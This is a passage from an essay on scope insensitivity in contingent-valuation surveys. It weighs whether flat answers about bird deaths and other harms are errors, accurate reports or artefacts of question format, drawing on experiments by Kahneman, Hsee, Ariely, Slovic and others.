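Weak assumptions are enough to show that her offers should differ noticeably. Suppose she thinks that each bird after the first 2,000 matters only a hundredth as much as each of the first 2,000. If $80 is the right offer for the first 2,000, she should pay about $159 for all 200,000, which is twice as much. If each later bird matters a tenth as much, she should pay $872. A proportional offer of $8,000 requires the much stronger assumption that all the birds matter equally. A person whose concern falls away even faster than in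 the first case can reject the second premise, but she would have to say why.

The woman is imaginary, and the averages of three separate groups only roughly indicate what one person would say on three occasions. A survey by Kemp and Maxwell gives better evidence that such inconsistencies occur. People who considered protection against oil spills off Alaska by itself were willing to pay $85 for it. When people instead named a sum for environmental programmes in general and then divided it step by step, they allotted 29 cents to the same protection. The first value is almost 300 times the second, and it would be hard to defend both.

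But the argument does not show which answer has to change. If the woman decides that every bird is worth the same, she can keep any one of her three offers and adjust the other two.

| Offer she keeps | Offer for 2,000 birds | Offer for 20,000 birds | Offer for 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for 2,000 birds | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| $78 for 20,000 birds | $7.80 | $78 | $780 |
| $88 for 200,000 birds | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 |

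All three rows are consistent. People who cite the bird survey as an example of bias often have the first row in mind and conclude that the shoppers offered too little for 200,000 birds, but the last row implies that they offered far too much for 2,000. The first row also leads to impossible amounts if extended far enough. By some estimates the world has at least 50 billion birds, and at 4 cents each, a household would owe $2 billion to save them all. Payments have to level off somewhere because households run out of money. A limited budget is no reason for judgements of how bad the deaths are to level off too, so it is more plausible to expect proportionality from those judgements than from offers of money.

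If the woman judged by prototype, basing all three offers on the same image of one oil-soaked bird, then she didn't take the number of birds into account in any of them, and she has no good reason to hold one offer fixed while she corrects the others.

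## The case that scope-sensitive answers are produced by the format

An interviewer could help the woman with three inconsistent offers by showing her all three numbers of birds at once and asking her again. She would probably offer more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. People who think flat answers are errors would say that she had corrected an oversight, but that is true only if she already cared about the number. Seeing the numbers together might instead have given her a new concern that would not last.

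The question format could produce scope-sensitive answers in at least four ways. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the options, whether or not the difference matters. People may also keep their later answers consistent with an arbitrary first one, or take the changed number as a hint about what the researcher considers important. If they have to choose, they may have no way to say that the options are equal or that they cannot tell.

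### Differences that matter only side by side

Hsee, who proposed the evaluability hypothesis, also made one of the main arguments against trusting comparisons. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) point out that people usually compare several options when choosing but then live with only one. While comparing, people overestimate how much a difference in amount will affect their happiness later.

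In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures and predicted how they would feel about each, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). The others saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness with all four figures in view | Happiness with one figure in view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
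| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw one figure were pleased to have sold any copies at all, and ratings for 80 and 240 copies did not differ significantly. Students who saw all four figures rated 240 copies more than five points higher than 80. They also put 80 copies on the unhappy side of the scale, probably because it was near the bottom of the list. If 80 had been the highest figure on the list, they might well have rated it much higher.

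These students only imagined their feelings, so a second experiment used a real task. Some of its 360 students compared four lists of words and predicted how they would feel after reading each. They expected to be unhappier after 25 negative words than after 10 (3.33 against 4.00 on the same scale) and happier after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who actually read one list felt about the same after 25 negative words as after 10 (4.64 and 4.62), and no better after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.27 and 6.69). Other students saw only one list before predicting, and their answers resembled the readers'. Comparing the lists, rather than predicting in itself, therefore seems to have made students exaggerate the effect of the number of words.

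People can end up worse off as a result. Hsee and Zhang offered students in China a 15-gram chocolate to eat while writing about a failure in their lives, or a 5-gram chocolate to eat while writing about a success. Some students chose for others who they knew would never hear about the option not chosen, and 65 per cent of these choosers picked the failure and the large chocolate. But students who received only one of the two combinations were much happier with the success and the small chocolate (2.41 against −0.71, on a scale from −4 to 4). Those given the large chocolate reported enjoying the chocolate itself no more than those given the small one.

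Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the first two experiments with 824 people online. They replicated the result for the poem book but not the one for the words. Their participants copied and pasted the words, whereas the original participants read them, which may have made a difference. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *Distinction Bias*. So there is good evidence that seeing several amounts together spreads people's answers out, but less evidence that the spread-out answers are wrong about how people will feel.

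Even an accurate comparison can give too much weight to the wrong thing. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A*, a blog post about work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, illustrates this with the two music dictionaries. A buyer who sees both will notice that one has twice as many entries. But she may seldom need the extra entries, and they could make the book heavier and slower to search, so the torn cover might matter more in everyday use. A seller can exploit such comparisons by advertising a screen with 1.073 billion colours against a rival's 16.7 million, while saying little about the battery. The blogger would still rather have all the information and trust himself to work out what is important.

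This argument probably does not carry over to deaths. An extra dictionary entry has value only if somebody looks it up, but an extra dead bird has lost its life whether or not anyone compares it with another. Hsee and Zhang also claim bias only when people predict what it will be like to experience one option by itself. They recommend comparing options for other goals, such as finding the college applicants with the most academic potential. Someone judging how bad an oil spill is does not have to predict their own happiness.

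People who think comparison corrects an omission can cite another result from the same paper. When students judged the poem book by a professor's grade, from A to D, their judgements were almost the same whether they saw one grade or all four. They already knew what each grade meant, so seeing the other grades added nothing. If contrast inflated every difference, it should have inflated the differences between grades too.

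A more direct test would include a difference that respondents consider irrelevant, such as the serial numbers of two waste-oil ponds. If contrast alone produces sensitivity, the serial numbers should affect people's ratings too. If people respond to the death toll but ignore the serial numbers, they must be using their own view of which numbers matter.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

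People who answer several questions in a row usually want their answers to fit together. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that this consistency can make people seem to have settled values when they don't.

They played an unpleasant high-pitched noise to 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78, and said whether they would listen to the noise again for 300 seconds for that sum. The students then named the least they would accept for 100, 300 and 600 seconds of it. Each time, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for less heard the noise and received the computer's price. As at the card show, the best strategy was to name one's true price.

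Students with high social security numbers asked for an average of $5.76 to listen to a noise, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55, although the digits had nothing to do with the noise. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer. The order of the questions also had a large effect.

| | First request | Second request | Third request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest noise first | $3.78 (100 seconds) | $5.56 (300 seconds) | $7.15 (600 seconds) |
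| Longest noise first | $5.16 (600 seconds) | $3.65 (300 seconds) | $2.01 (100 seconds) |

Comparing first requests means comparing different people, each of whom had priced only one length of noise. One group's noise was six times as long as the other's, but its average request was only 37 per cent higher, a scope elasticity of about 0.17. Comparing the first and last requests of the same people gives an elasticity of 0.36 for those who started with the shortest noise and 0.53 for those who started with the longest. The two groups also put very different prices on 300 seconds of noise, depending on whether they had just priced a shorter or a longer one.

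Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have only a rough range of acceptable prices. Chance partly determines where in that range their first answer falls, but they then keep later answers consistent with it. A student who asked for $5 to hear 600 seconds of noise has to ask for less to hear 300 seconds, and one who asked for $4 to hear 100 seconds has to ask for more. An observer who saw only the later answers would think both students knew what a minute of noise was worth to them.

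Another experiment in the same paper suggests otherwise. It used noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and both the suggested sums and the computer's prices were much lower than in the experiment with longer noises. Students asked for an average of 66 cents for 60 seconds. In the other experiment, 100 seconds cost at least $2.01, three times as much for a noise less than twice as long. Students in each experiment asked for more money for longer noises, but the amounts were inconsistent between the two experiments.

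Frederick and Fischhoff's study found the same problem with household goods. The gap between the prices for a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as big when one person gave both. This was true even of toilet paper, and most people have a fair idea of how much a few rolls are, so a lack of background knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Researchers disagree about how strongly arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay. Ariely and colleagues also asked 55 business students about products such as a cordless keyboard. The fifth of students whose social security numbers had the highest last two digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make Summer*, present evidence that such results may not be robust. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic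 Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, reply that this evidence was entirely consistent with the original experiments. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes an abstract by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who found very weak effects for common market goods. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the earlier results on preferences as inconsistent. This dispute does not bear on how question order affected the price of the noise, because that effect did not depend on social security numbers.

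Ariely and colleagues' own data provide the best reply to them. In the experiment with shorter noises, the suggested sum moved all of a student's prices up or down but left the ratios between them about the same. In the experiment with longer noises, students also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, and the suggested sum had no detectable effect on the ranking. The arbitrary part seems to be the number of dollars people attach to an experience. Scope sensitivity concerns the ratios, and a person can be quite sure that ten minutes of noise is much worse than two without knowing what either is worth in money.

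Stable ratios might still reflect a shared habit of adjusting answers to the amount, since anyone can work out that a longer noise should cost more. For the noise and the household goods, answers differed less between people who each saw only one amount than they did when one person saw several. If they had differed as much, this explanation would be much weaker.

### Taking the changed number as a hint

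Suppose a survey describes two oil spills in the same words, except that one killed 2,000 birds and the other 200,000. A respondent who cannot judge how bad either number is can still guess that the researcher changed it for a reason. People do not usually point out differences they consider irrelevant, so she concludes that the number is supposed to matter and gives the second spill a worse rating. Someone who reads about only one spill also sees a number, but nothing singles it out from the other details.

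This explanation can be tested because it depends on what the respondent believes about the researcher. The researcher could tell her that a computer drew both numbers at random, or also change a dozen other details so that the number does not stand out. If she remains just as sensitive to the number, she was probably not responding to a hint from the researcher.

The experiments with noise provide some indirect evidence about whether people take hints from the numbers in a question. Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students whether they would listen to three different sounds again for 10, 50 and 90 cents, or for the same sums in reverse order. Students who treated the sums as information about a fair price should have asked for the same amount once they had seen all three. But those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the last sound, and those who had started at 10 cents asked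 for 45. They seem to have stuck to their own first answers instead of learning from the sums. Still, a person might ignore a suggested price and yet take a hint when the number of victims is the only thing that changes.

A wish to please the researcher is also a less plausible explanation when answers can cost people money. At the sports card show, ordinary visitors who saw both bundles bid more for the larger one, even though they might have had to pay for it. Surveys about birds rarely involve real payments, so a hint about what the researcher wants could have more influence there.

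Those who trust comparisons can also accept that people take the hint but deny that this does any harm. A doctor who asks about allergies signals that allergies matter, but that doesn't make the patient's answer less true. Similarly, the survey might remind people of something they care about but would have overlooked. The analogy is limited, because the patient had the allergy before the doctor asked, while the two sides disagree about whether the respondent already cared about the number.

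### Having to pick one

Many comparisons also require a choice. In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), visitors to a website decided whether a driverless car should stay on course and kill one person or group, or swerve and kill another. More than 2.3 million people made 40 million decisions. They strongly preferred to spare more lives and to spare the young.

These two options gave people no way to say that the car should not discriminate. In 2020, the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported studies that added the option of treating both sides equally. An overwhelming majority wanted the car to ignore age, gender and status. Some of the Moral Machine's apparent preference for the young may therefore have come from people who would have chosen equal treatment if they could.

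This result should not be extended to the number of lives, because Bigman and Gray were objecting to decisions based on personal features, and they noted that the preference for saving more people agreed with earlier research. Equal treatment is also ambiguous when the groups differ in size. It could mean that the car should ignore group size, but it could equally mean that each person counts the same, in which case the car should save the larger group.

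*Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a paper on public debates about driverless cars, reports a survey that let participants express no preference between swerving and continuing. They did so in nearly one in five scenarios, but the results on saving more lives were similar to the Moral Machine's. The preference for saving more people therefore persisted when people were free not to choose. Participants still saw both groups together, so the result does not rule out that the contrast between the groups, or a hint in the question's format, influenced their answers.

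There is a further reason to doubt that forced choice can produce this preference by itself. Let p be the share of people who prefer to save the larger group, u the share who have no preference, and t the probability that someone without a preference picks the larger group anyway. The share of answers in favour of the larger group is then:

observed share = p + t × u

Suppose that 50 per cent of people prefer to save the larger group, 10 per cent prefer to save the smaller one, and 40 per cent have no preference. If people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose, t is 0.5 and 70 per cent of all respondents choose the larger group. The share among people who do have a preference is 83 per cent, so forced choice would make the public look less sensitive to numbers than it is. It exaggerates sensitivity only if people with no preference tend to choose by the numbers. If they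 always do, the observed share rises to 90 per cent.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from people who had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients in the 14 pairs differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. About 17 per cent of the answers went against the majority's choice for that pair. Some of the people who gave these answers may have firmly disagreed with the majority, while others may have had no view and picked at random. We cannot tell which from the choices alone.

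Dickerson and colleagues also tested language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest. When asked repeatedly about the same pair of patients, a model nearly always picked the same one, whereas people were often divided. The models sometimes disagreed with most people. When two patients differed only in their number of dependants, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer. Unlike people, the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Further training on a small number of human decisions made them more willing to express indecision, but they still did not reproduce the human pattern of uncertainty.

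A choice also doesn't show how strong a preference is. Someone who would pay only a cent more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000 will choose the 200,000, and so will someone who would pay a hundred times as much for the larger number. Near-unanimous choices can look like high sensitivity to scope even when the underlying elasticity is close to zero. A defender of comparison can accept this and still maintain that the ranking is right.

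### How much a sensitive answer proves

All four explanations describe how someone who did not care about the number might give a sensitive answer anyway, and an answer that such a person would often give is weak evidence of caring. Suppose that half of all people care about the number of victims. When they see two harms together, 95 per cent of those who care call the larger one much worse, but so do 70 per cent of those who don't. (These figures are invented.) The probability that someone who gives this answer cares about the number is:

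0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.58

A sensitive answer raises the probability that the respondent cares about the size of the harm only from 50 to 58 per cent. If the question gave no hints and allowed people to say that they had no preference, perhaps only 10 per cent of those who don't care would give the sensitive answer, and the probability would rise to 90 per cent.

In both cases, a sensitive answer is evidence that the person cares about the number. It would be evidence against this only if people who care were less likely to give a sensitive answer than people who don't, and none of the four explanations implies that. The explanations also don't make a flat answer more trustworthy, since people who care about the number can give flat answers too.

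## The case that an insensitive answer can be an accurate report

Some people who give nearly the same answer for small and large harms may mean what they say. Someone who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 might place very little value on the extra birds. She might be paying for the satisfaction of helping, or to express how wrong she thinks it is to let birds drown in oil. She might also believe that harms to different individuals do not add up morally. In each case her answer would be accurate, though it might not answer the question the researcher had in mind.

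### When extra birds add little

The first of a good thing is usually worth more to people than the hundredth. A power curve describes this:

V = k × N^b

Suppose the value of saving N birds is V = kN^b, where k is a constant and b is the elasticity. A hundredfold increase in N then multiplies V by 100^b, which is 10 if b is 0.5 and about 1.6 if b is 0.1. The average offers in Atlanta had an elasticity of roughly 0.02, which gives a multiplier of about 1.1.

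Each of these curves is consistent, but some are more plausible than others. One way to judge them is to start from $80 for 2,000 birds and extend each curve beyond the numbers in the survey.

| Elasticity | One bird | 2,000 birds | 200,000 birds | 50 billion birds (by low estimates, all there are) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.79 | $80 | $800 | $400,000 |
| 0.1 | $37 | $80 | $127 | $439 |
| 0.02 | $69 | $80 | $88 | $112 |

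A person on the lowest curve would pay $69 to save a single bird, but only about $40 more to save every other bird in the world. It is hard to believe that anyone values birds this way. The curve with an elasticity of 0.5 is reasonable for small numbers of birds, but no ordinary household could pay the amount it gives for the largest number.

A defender can say that the curve's elasticity need not be constant, so it might rise steeply for the first few hundred birds and then level off. Carson points out that economic theory allows a flat stretch unless one assumes that people always want more. But the shopper would still need a reason to stop caring about further deaths before the 2,000th bird. If she cares only about the survival of the species, she has a good reason to treat all three death tolls alike, since even the largest is about 2 per cent of the population. But for the same reason,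 she should offer almost nothing to prevent any of them.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, doubt that ordinary economic reasons can explain flat answers. The sums are too small to strain a household's budget, and reminding people of other things they could pay for barely changes their offers. In an early survey by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean up all of Ontario's polluted lakes than those in one region. If a few clean lakes really satisfied the public, Kahneman and colleagues remark, this would be good news for polluters. (Carson estimates from Kahneman's own graph that the difference was 50 per cent, which is not so little.)

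Diminishing value is a better defence when one unit of a good can substitute for another. Diamond and colleagues asked some people what they would pay to protect one wilderness area in the western United States, and others what they would pay to protect all 57. According to Carson, the averages were $28.54 for the single area and $78.90 for all 57. The single area had about a tenth of the total acreage, so the elasticity of payment with respect to acreage was about 0.44. Someone who mainly wants some wilderness to exist, or who expects to visit one or two areas, could easily defend these amounts. Birds' lives do not substitute for one another in this way, because the last death is as bad as the first to a shopper who cares about what happens to each bird.

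### Paying for the satisfaction of helping

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, propose that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. On this view the shopper values contributing to a good cause, and she contributes just as much whether her money helps 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Their evidence comes from a telephone survey in the Vancouver area. One group valued improved environmental services, then improved disaster preparedness, and finally better equipment and trained staff for rescues. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and staff.

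| Average offer | Environmental services | Disaster preparedness | Rescue equipment and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (66 people) | $136 | $29 | $14 |
| Second group (78 people) | | $152 | $75 |
| Third group (74 people) | | | $123 |

The three groups' first answers did not differ significantly, although Kahneman and Knetsch regarded each good as part of the one before it. People who considered rescue equipment alone valued it at $123, while those who had already valued two broader goods valued it at $14.

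Carson replies that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, so its $136 and the second group's $152 are not offers for a whole and its part. The answers looked more sensible where one good was more clearly part of the other, with median offers of $50 for disaster preparedness and $25 for rescue equipment.

Some people seem to think as Kahneman and Knetsch describe. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) describes an interview with a Wisconsin resident who had offered $100 to protect water quality in one chain of lakes and $100 to protect it in all the lakes of two counties. The resident explained that $100 was the most the family would give to any such programme and had nothing to do with the cost of cleaning a lake. The answer is an accurate statement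 of what the family would contribute. Carson adds that economists do not object to this motive as long as people would really pay.

The explanation suits the bird survey less well, because the shoppers would have paid through higher prices, not donations. *Warm glow*, the economist James Andreoni's term for the pleasure of giving, is part of a theory of voluntary gifts, and Carson notes that the theory assigns none to anonymous taxes. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* tested whether people treat such payments as contributions. It found that a model of altruism explained their offers for environmental quality except when the question framed the payments as taxes. Higher prices seem closer to a tax than to a gift.

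Moral satisfaction also cannot explain every case in which people value a thing differently on its own than as part of something larger. Bishop (2018) points out that this happens with private goods and in real transactions too, and buyers of private goods are not usually trying to do good.

Kahneman and Ritov's *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994) supports this case less than it first seems to. Visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 environmental and other public problems on one of four scales. Ranking the problems by the satisfaction people expected from contributing gave an order close to ranking them by the sums people offered (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order). But the correlation between political support and the sums was also 0.84, which suggests that all the scales picked up something more general than the pleasure of giving.

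### Expressing an attitude

Kahneman and colleagues call this general factor an attitude, meaning how strongly a person likes or dislikes something. They break down an answer as follows:

X = A + S + e

An answer (X) combines the feeling that all the scales share (A), whatever matters only to the particular question (S), and random error (e). If the feeling is about a kind of wrong, and the question doesn't bring in the size of the harm, the answer can stay the same as the harm grows and still be accurate.

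Their clearest example is an experiment by Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein about companies whose products had injured customers. People rated a company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether the injury was mild or severe. This makes sense, since the severity of the injury doesn't change how reckless the company was. But people who said how severely the company should be punished, or how much it should pay in punitive damages, took the severity of the injury into account.

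Even before she hears how many birds have died, a shopper might similarly think it disgraceful to leave ponds of waste oil uncovered. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* reports that people offer more money to deal with a harm when humans caused it than when it has a natural cause, although the difference is not large. Blame therefore has some influence on how much they offer.

But in the survey, the shopper had to answer a different question, namely what she would pay for nets that keep birds alive. The number of birds matters more to that than to how disgraceful the pond owners are. Kahneman and colleagues think flat answers to such questions reveal people's attitudes, but they call it a bias to neglect the number where it is logically relevant.

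Sums of money are imprecise even as expressions of attitude. In the study of injured customers, differences between the cases accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in outrage ratings but only 6 per cent of the variation in dollar awards. When the researchers replaced each person's awards with their ranks, the share for awards rose to 51 per cent. People agreed fairly well about which companies deserved to pay more but very little about how much they should pay.

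### Reasons to value a part above the whole

Heberlein and colleagues asked people why they gave answers that seem to make no sense. They interviewed 617 people in a lake district of northern Wisconsin twice by telephone, about two weeks apart. For each of four issues, each person valued a part in one interview and the whole in the other. The averages below come from the first interview, so different people valued the part and the whole.

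| | Part | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Water quality (one chain of lakes, or all lakes in two counties) | $107 | $260 |
| Stopping Chippewa spear fishing (same areas) | $47 | $102 |
| Wolves in northern Wisconsin (300 or 800) | $42 | $40 |
| Biodiversity (two counties, or all of northern Wisconsin) | $173 | $125 |

The averages hid a good deal of insensitivity among individuals. Even for water quality, where the average offer more than doubled, only 41 per cent of people offered more for all the lakes than for the one chain.

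Thirty respondents later explained their answers. One had offered $500 for a population of 300 wolves but $100 for 800, out of concern that 800 would provoke public hostility and end up harming the wolves. This preference is consistent. Northern Wisconsin had about 200 wolves at the time, and respondents in general expected to be less satisfied with 800 than with 300, so they did not see the larger population as a greater benefit.

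Another respondent offered $500 for the chain of lakes and $100 for all the lakes, and explained that owning property on the chain brought a special responsibility for it. That is a good reason to care more about the chain than about other lakes, but it doesn't explain offering less for all the lakes, since they include the chain. The two offers are consistent only if the respondent expected the larger programme to do less for the chain, perhaps by spreading the money across more lakes. Carson notes that people often doubt that vague, large programmes will deliver much.

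Heberlein and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to scope is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid answer. The wolf results do show that it is not necessary. It is less clear how often people have such reasons, because the researchers picked the 30 to represent every pattern of answers, and their statistical models explained at most about 7 per cent of the variation in who valued the part more. The bird case also differs from the wolf case, because hardly anyone would think saving 200,000 birds from oil is worse than saving 2,000.

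### Moral views on which numbers do not simply add up

Some philosophers reject the idea that a harm to many people is worse in proportion to their number. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagines having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argues that nobody would suffer the loss of five lives, because each person would lose only his own. Similarly, many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. But if a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one.

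On Taurek's account, a shopper who values birds as she might value paintings should count them. If she thinks of each bird as having its own life to lose, she could adapt his argument about people. She might say that $80 is the most she should give up to prevent a creature's death, and that no creature loses more when others die too. This would justify paying the same amount for any number of birds, but it would also commit her to paying $80 for one bird. Taurek's coin toss is also meant for conflicts in which helping some people means abandoning others. It gives her no reason to be indifferent between saving 2,000 birds and saving those 2,000 plus 198,000 more.

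Alex Voorhoeve defends a less radical view in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to lose and the worse off they are. Voorhoeve adds up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Roughly, a weaker claim counts if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. For example, someone may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, but she may not let a stranger die to spare herself a headache. So enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

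Limited aggregation, the view that weak claims don't count beside much stronger ones, however many there are, could make some insensitive answers accurate. A person who says that a death is worse than a thousand headaches, and also worse than a million, may be stating a principle, and she can still think that a million headaches are worse than a thousand. Limited aggregation doesn't support insensitive answers about the birds, because they all face the same harm, so none of their claims is too weak to count beside the others.

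### Would the answer survive a comparison?

If the shopper's values really follow a curve with an elasticity of 0.02, the curve should stay the same however many numbers she sees, and she should offer about $80, $84 and $88 when she sees all three. But in Frederick and Fischhoff's study of household goods, prices for a small and a large quantity were further apart when the same person gave both than when each person priced only one, so no single curve fits both sets of prices. The prices that people gave in isolation might still be the accurate ones, if comparison distorted the others, but diminishing value alone is no reason to think it did.

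A follower of Taurek should be just as steady, since Taurek would toss a coin even with both groups in view. Surveys about driverless cars found a strong preference for saving more lives, so very few people seem to follow him. His principle is therefore unlikely to explain many of the flat answers people give when asked about one harm at a time.

The respondent who worried about 800 wolves would probably pass the test, because their reason already took both numbers into account. Most of Heberlein and colleagues' respondents did not offer more for the whole, even though they valued both. But respondents could have forgotten their earlier figure after two weeks, so this is weaker evidence than a side-by-side question would provide.

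The moral satisfaction people get from giving may change with the format of the question, even if no one has made a mistake. Giving to the only programme on offer is a different act from giving to the smaller of two programmes at the same price, and people may get less satisfaction from the second.

### Two formats, two questions

People may be answering a different question in each format. Kahneman and colleagues argue that a person who judges an item alone compares it with others of its kind. For example, people correctly call a subcompact car small and a bald eagle big, although the car is much bigger than the eagle.

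In one study, 100 museum visitors rated the importance of two problems from 0 to 6: damage to coral reefs, and a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. The reefs scored higher than the cancer when each was rated first, before people had seen the other problem (3.78 against 3.24). The cancer scored higher when each was rated second, with both problems in mind (4.26 against 3.62). Both results can be accurate if reef damage is serious for an environmental problem, the cancer is fairly minor for a public health problem, and people give health priority over the environment.

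The same reply applies to numbers of victims. Someone who rates the deaths of 2,000 birds as 9 out of 10 in badness, and on another day gives the deaths of 200,000 the same rating, may mean only that each is terrible. She has not said that they are equally bad, and a researcher who concludes that she thinks so has misread her ratings.

But Kahneman and Ritov's results count against applying this explanation to the birds. When they paired an environmental problem with a health problem, 66 per cent of choices favoured the health problem, but among people who offered different amounts for the two, only 41 per cent offered more for the health problem. When both problems belonged to the same category, choices and offers largely agreed. Deaths of 2,000 and 200,000 birds are in the same category, so the explanation works only if the number itself changes what people compare the deaths with. For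 instance, people might compare 2,000 deaths with accidents at a single pond, and 200,000 with national disasters.

Sums of money are harder to reconcile than ratings, because the value of a dollar, like a length in metres, does not depend on what else one has in mind. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked 114 people to set punitive damages for a company whose faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury, for a company that had committed fraud, or for both. People who judged one case awarded a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Those who judged both awarded $2.5 million for the injury and $500,000 for the fraud. The participants may have had different comparisons in mind, but $5 million and $500,000 cannot both be what the fraudulent company deserves to pay.

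## The case that there is no preference before the question

The people who awarded $5 million or $500,000 against the fraudulent company may have had no figure in mind until the researchers asked for one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic introduces this idea with a story about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Similarly, people might perceive their preferences with some error, as they do their body temperature, know them directly, as they know the multiplication table, or construct them only when someone asks. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view.

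### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Much of that evidence comes from gambles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where players considered pairs of bets like this one:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

On average the two bets pay the same:

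(11/12) × 12 − (1/12) × 24 = 9 chips

(2/12) × 79 − (10/12) × 5 = 9 chips

Players chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent did so. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen reasons economists might dismiss such results, designed an experiment to address them, and still found the reversals.

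Slovic argues that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they have to give. A price is a sum of money, so people who set prices give more weight to the size of the winnings. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of money, preference reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

In another of Slovic's examples, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one of the four figures missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4 per cent of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Both groups saw the programmes side by side, so the difference came from the kind of answer they were asked to give. Anyone who treats side-by-side judgements as people's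 real preferences therefore has to say which ones they mean.

### How much of an answer is new

The constructed-preference view holds in its weak form that people build some of their answers on the spot, and in its strong form that nothing exists beforehand for an answer to match. The reversals are good evidence for the weak form but do not establish the strong one, just as a disagreement between two thermometers shows that at least one is wrong, not that the patient has no temperature. Slovic limits the view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environments. He denies that people read these preferences off a "master list", which leaves room for them to know some things beforehand.

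John Payne, David Schkade and William Desvousges asked people in Texas and North Carolina to value five environmental programmes in random order. The programmes concerned oil spills, air quality in the Grand Canyon, migratory birds, salmon and red wolves. People offered much more for whichever programme came first, even though they knew there would be five. This could be sensible, because money spent on one programme is no longer available for the next. But the total for all five also depended on the order, which a limited budget does not explain. People who valued oil spills first and wolves second offered more for the other three programmes than people who valued wolves first and oil spills second.

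People ranked oil spills highest whether researchers asked how much they would pay or how important the problem was. Payne concluded that people have some stable attitudes, and that ratings measure these better than sums of money do. He thought that for unfamiliar environmental goods, the way a researcher asks often affects the answer at least as much as these attitudes do.

The strong form can therefore be true of one part of a judgement and false of another. A shopper in Atlanta may have wanted fewer birds to die long before she saw the questionnaire, without having a view on how much more saving 200,000 was worth than saving 2,000.

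If only the weak form is true, some formats may come closer than others to what she already thinks about numbers, so it makes sense to look for them. If the strong form is true of her elasticity, the choice of format determines which elasticity she builds. Neither her flat answer nor the steeper one she would give with all three numbers in view is then a report, accurate or mistaken, of a preference she already had. She might still have built one of them more carefully than the other.

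### A building code

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring a preference to architecture, where the researcher helps to build something new, rather than to archaeology, where the researcher uncovers what was already there. They propose a code for surveys, modelled on architects' building codes, that lists the faults that can occur at each of eight stages in constructing an answer, along with remedies.

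One fault is to look at a problem too narrowly. People who value each programme by itself can offer more in total than they would pay for all the programmes together. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote another fault, which is that people may try to solve the wrong problem, using objectives that would not matter most to them if they thought about it. Slovic adds that the process of constructing a preference should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness, and he holds that the truth of the preference lies more in this process than in its result. With Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, he recommended that people judge separately how much each aspect of a decision matters to them and then combine these judgements by an explicit rule.

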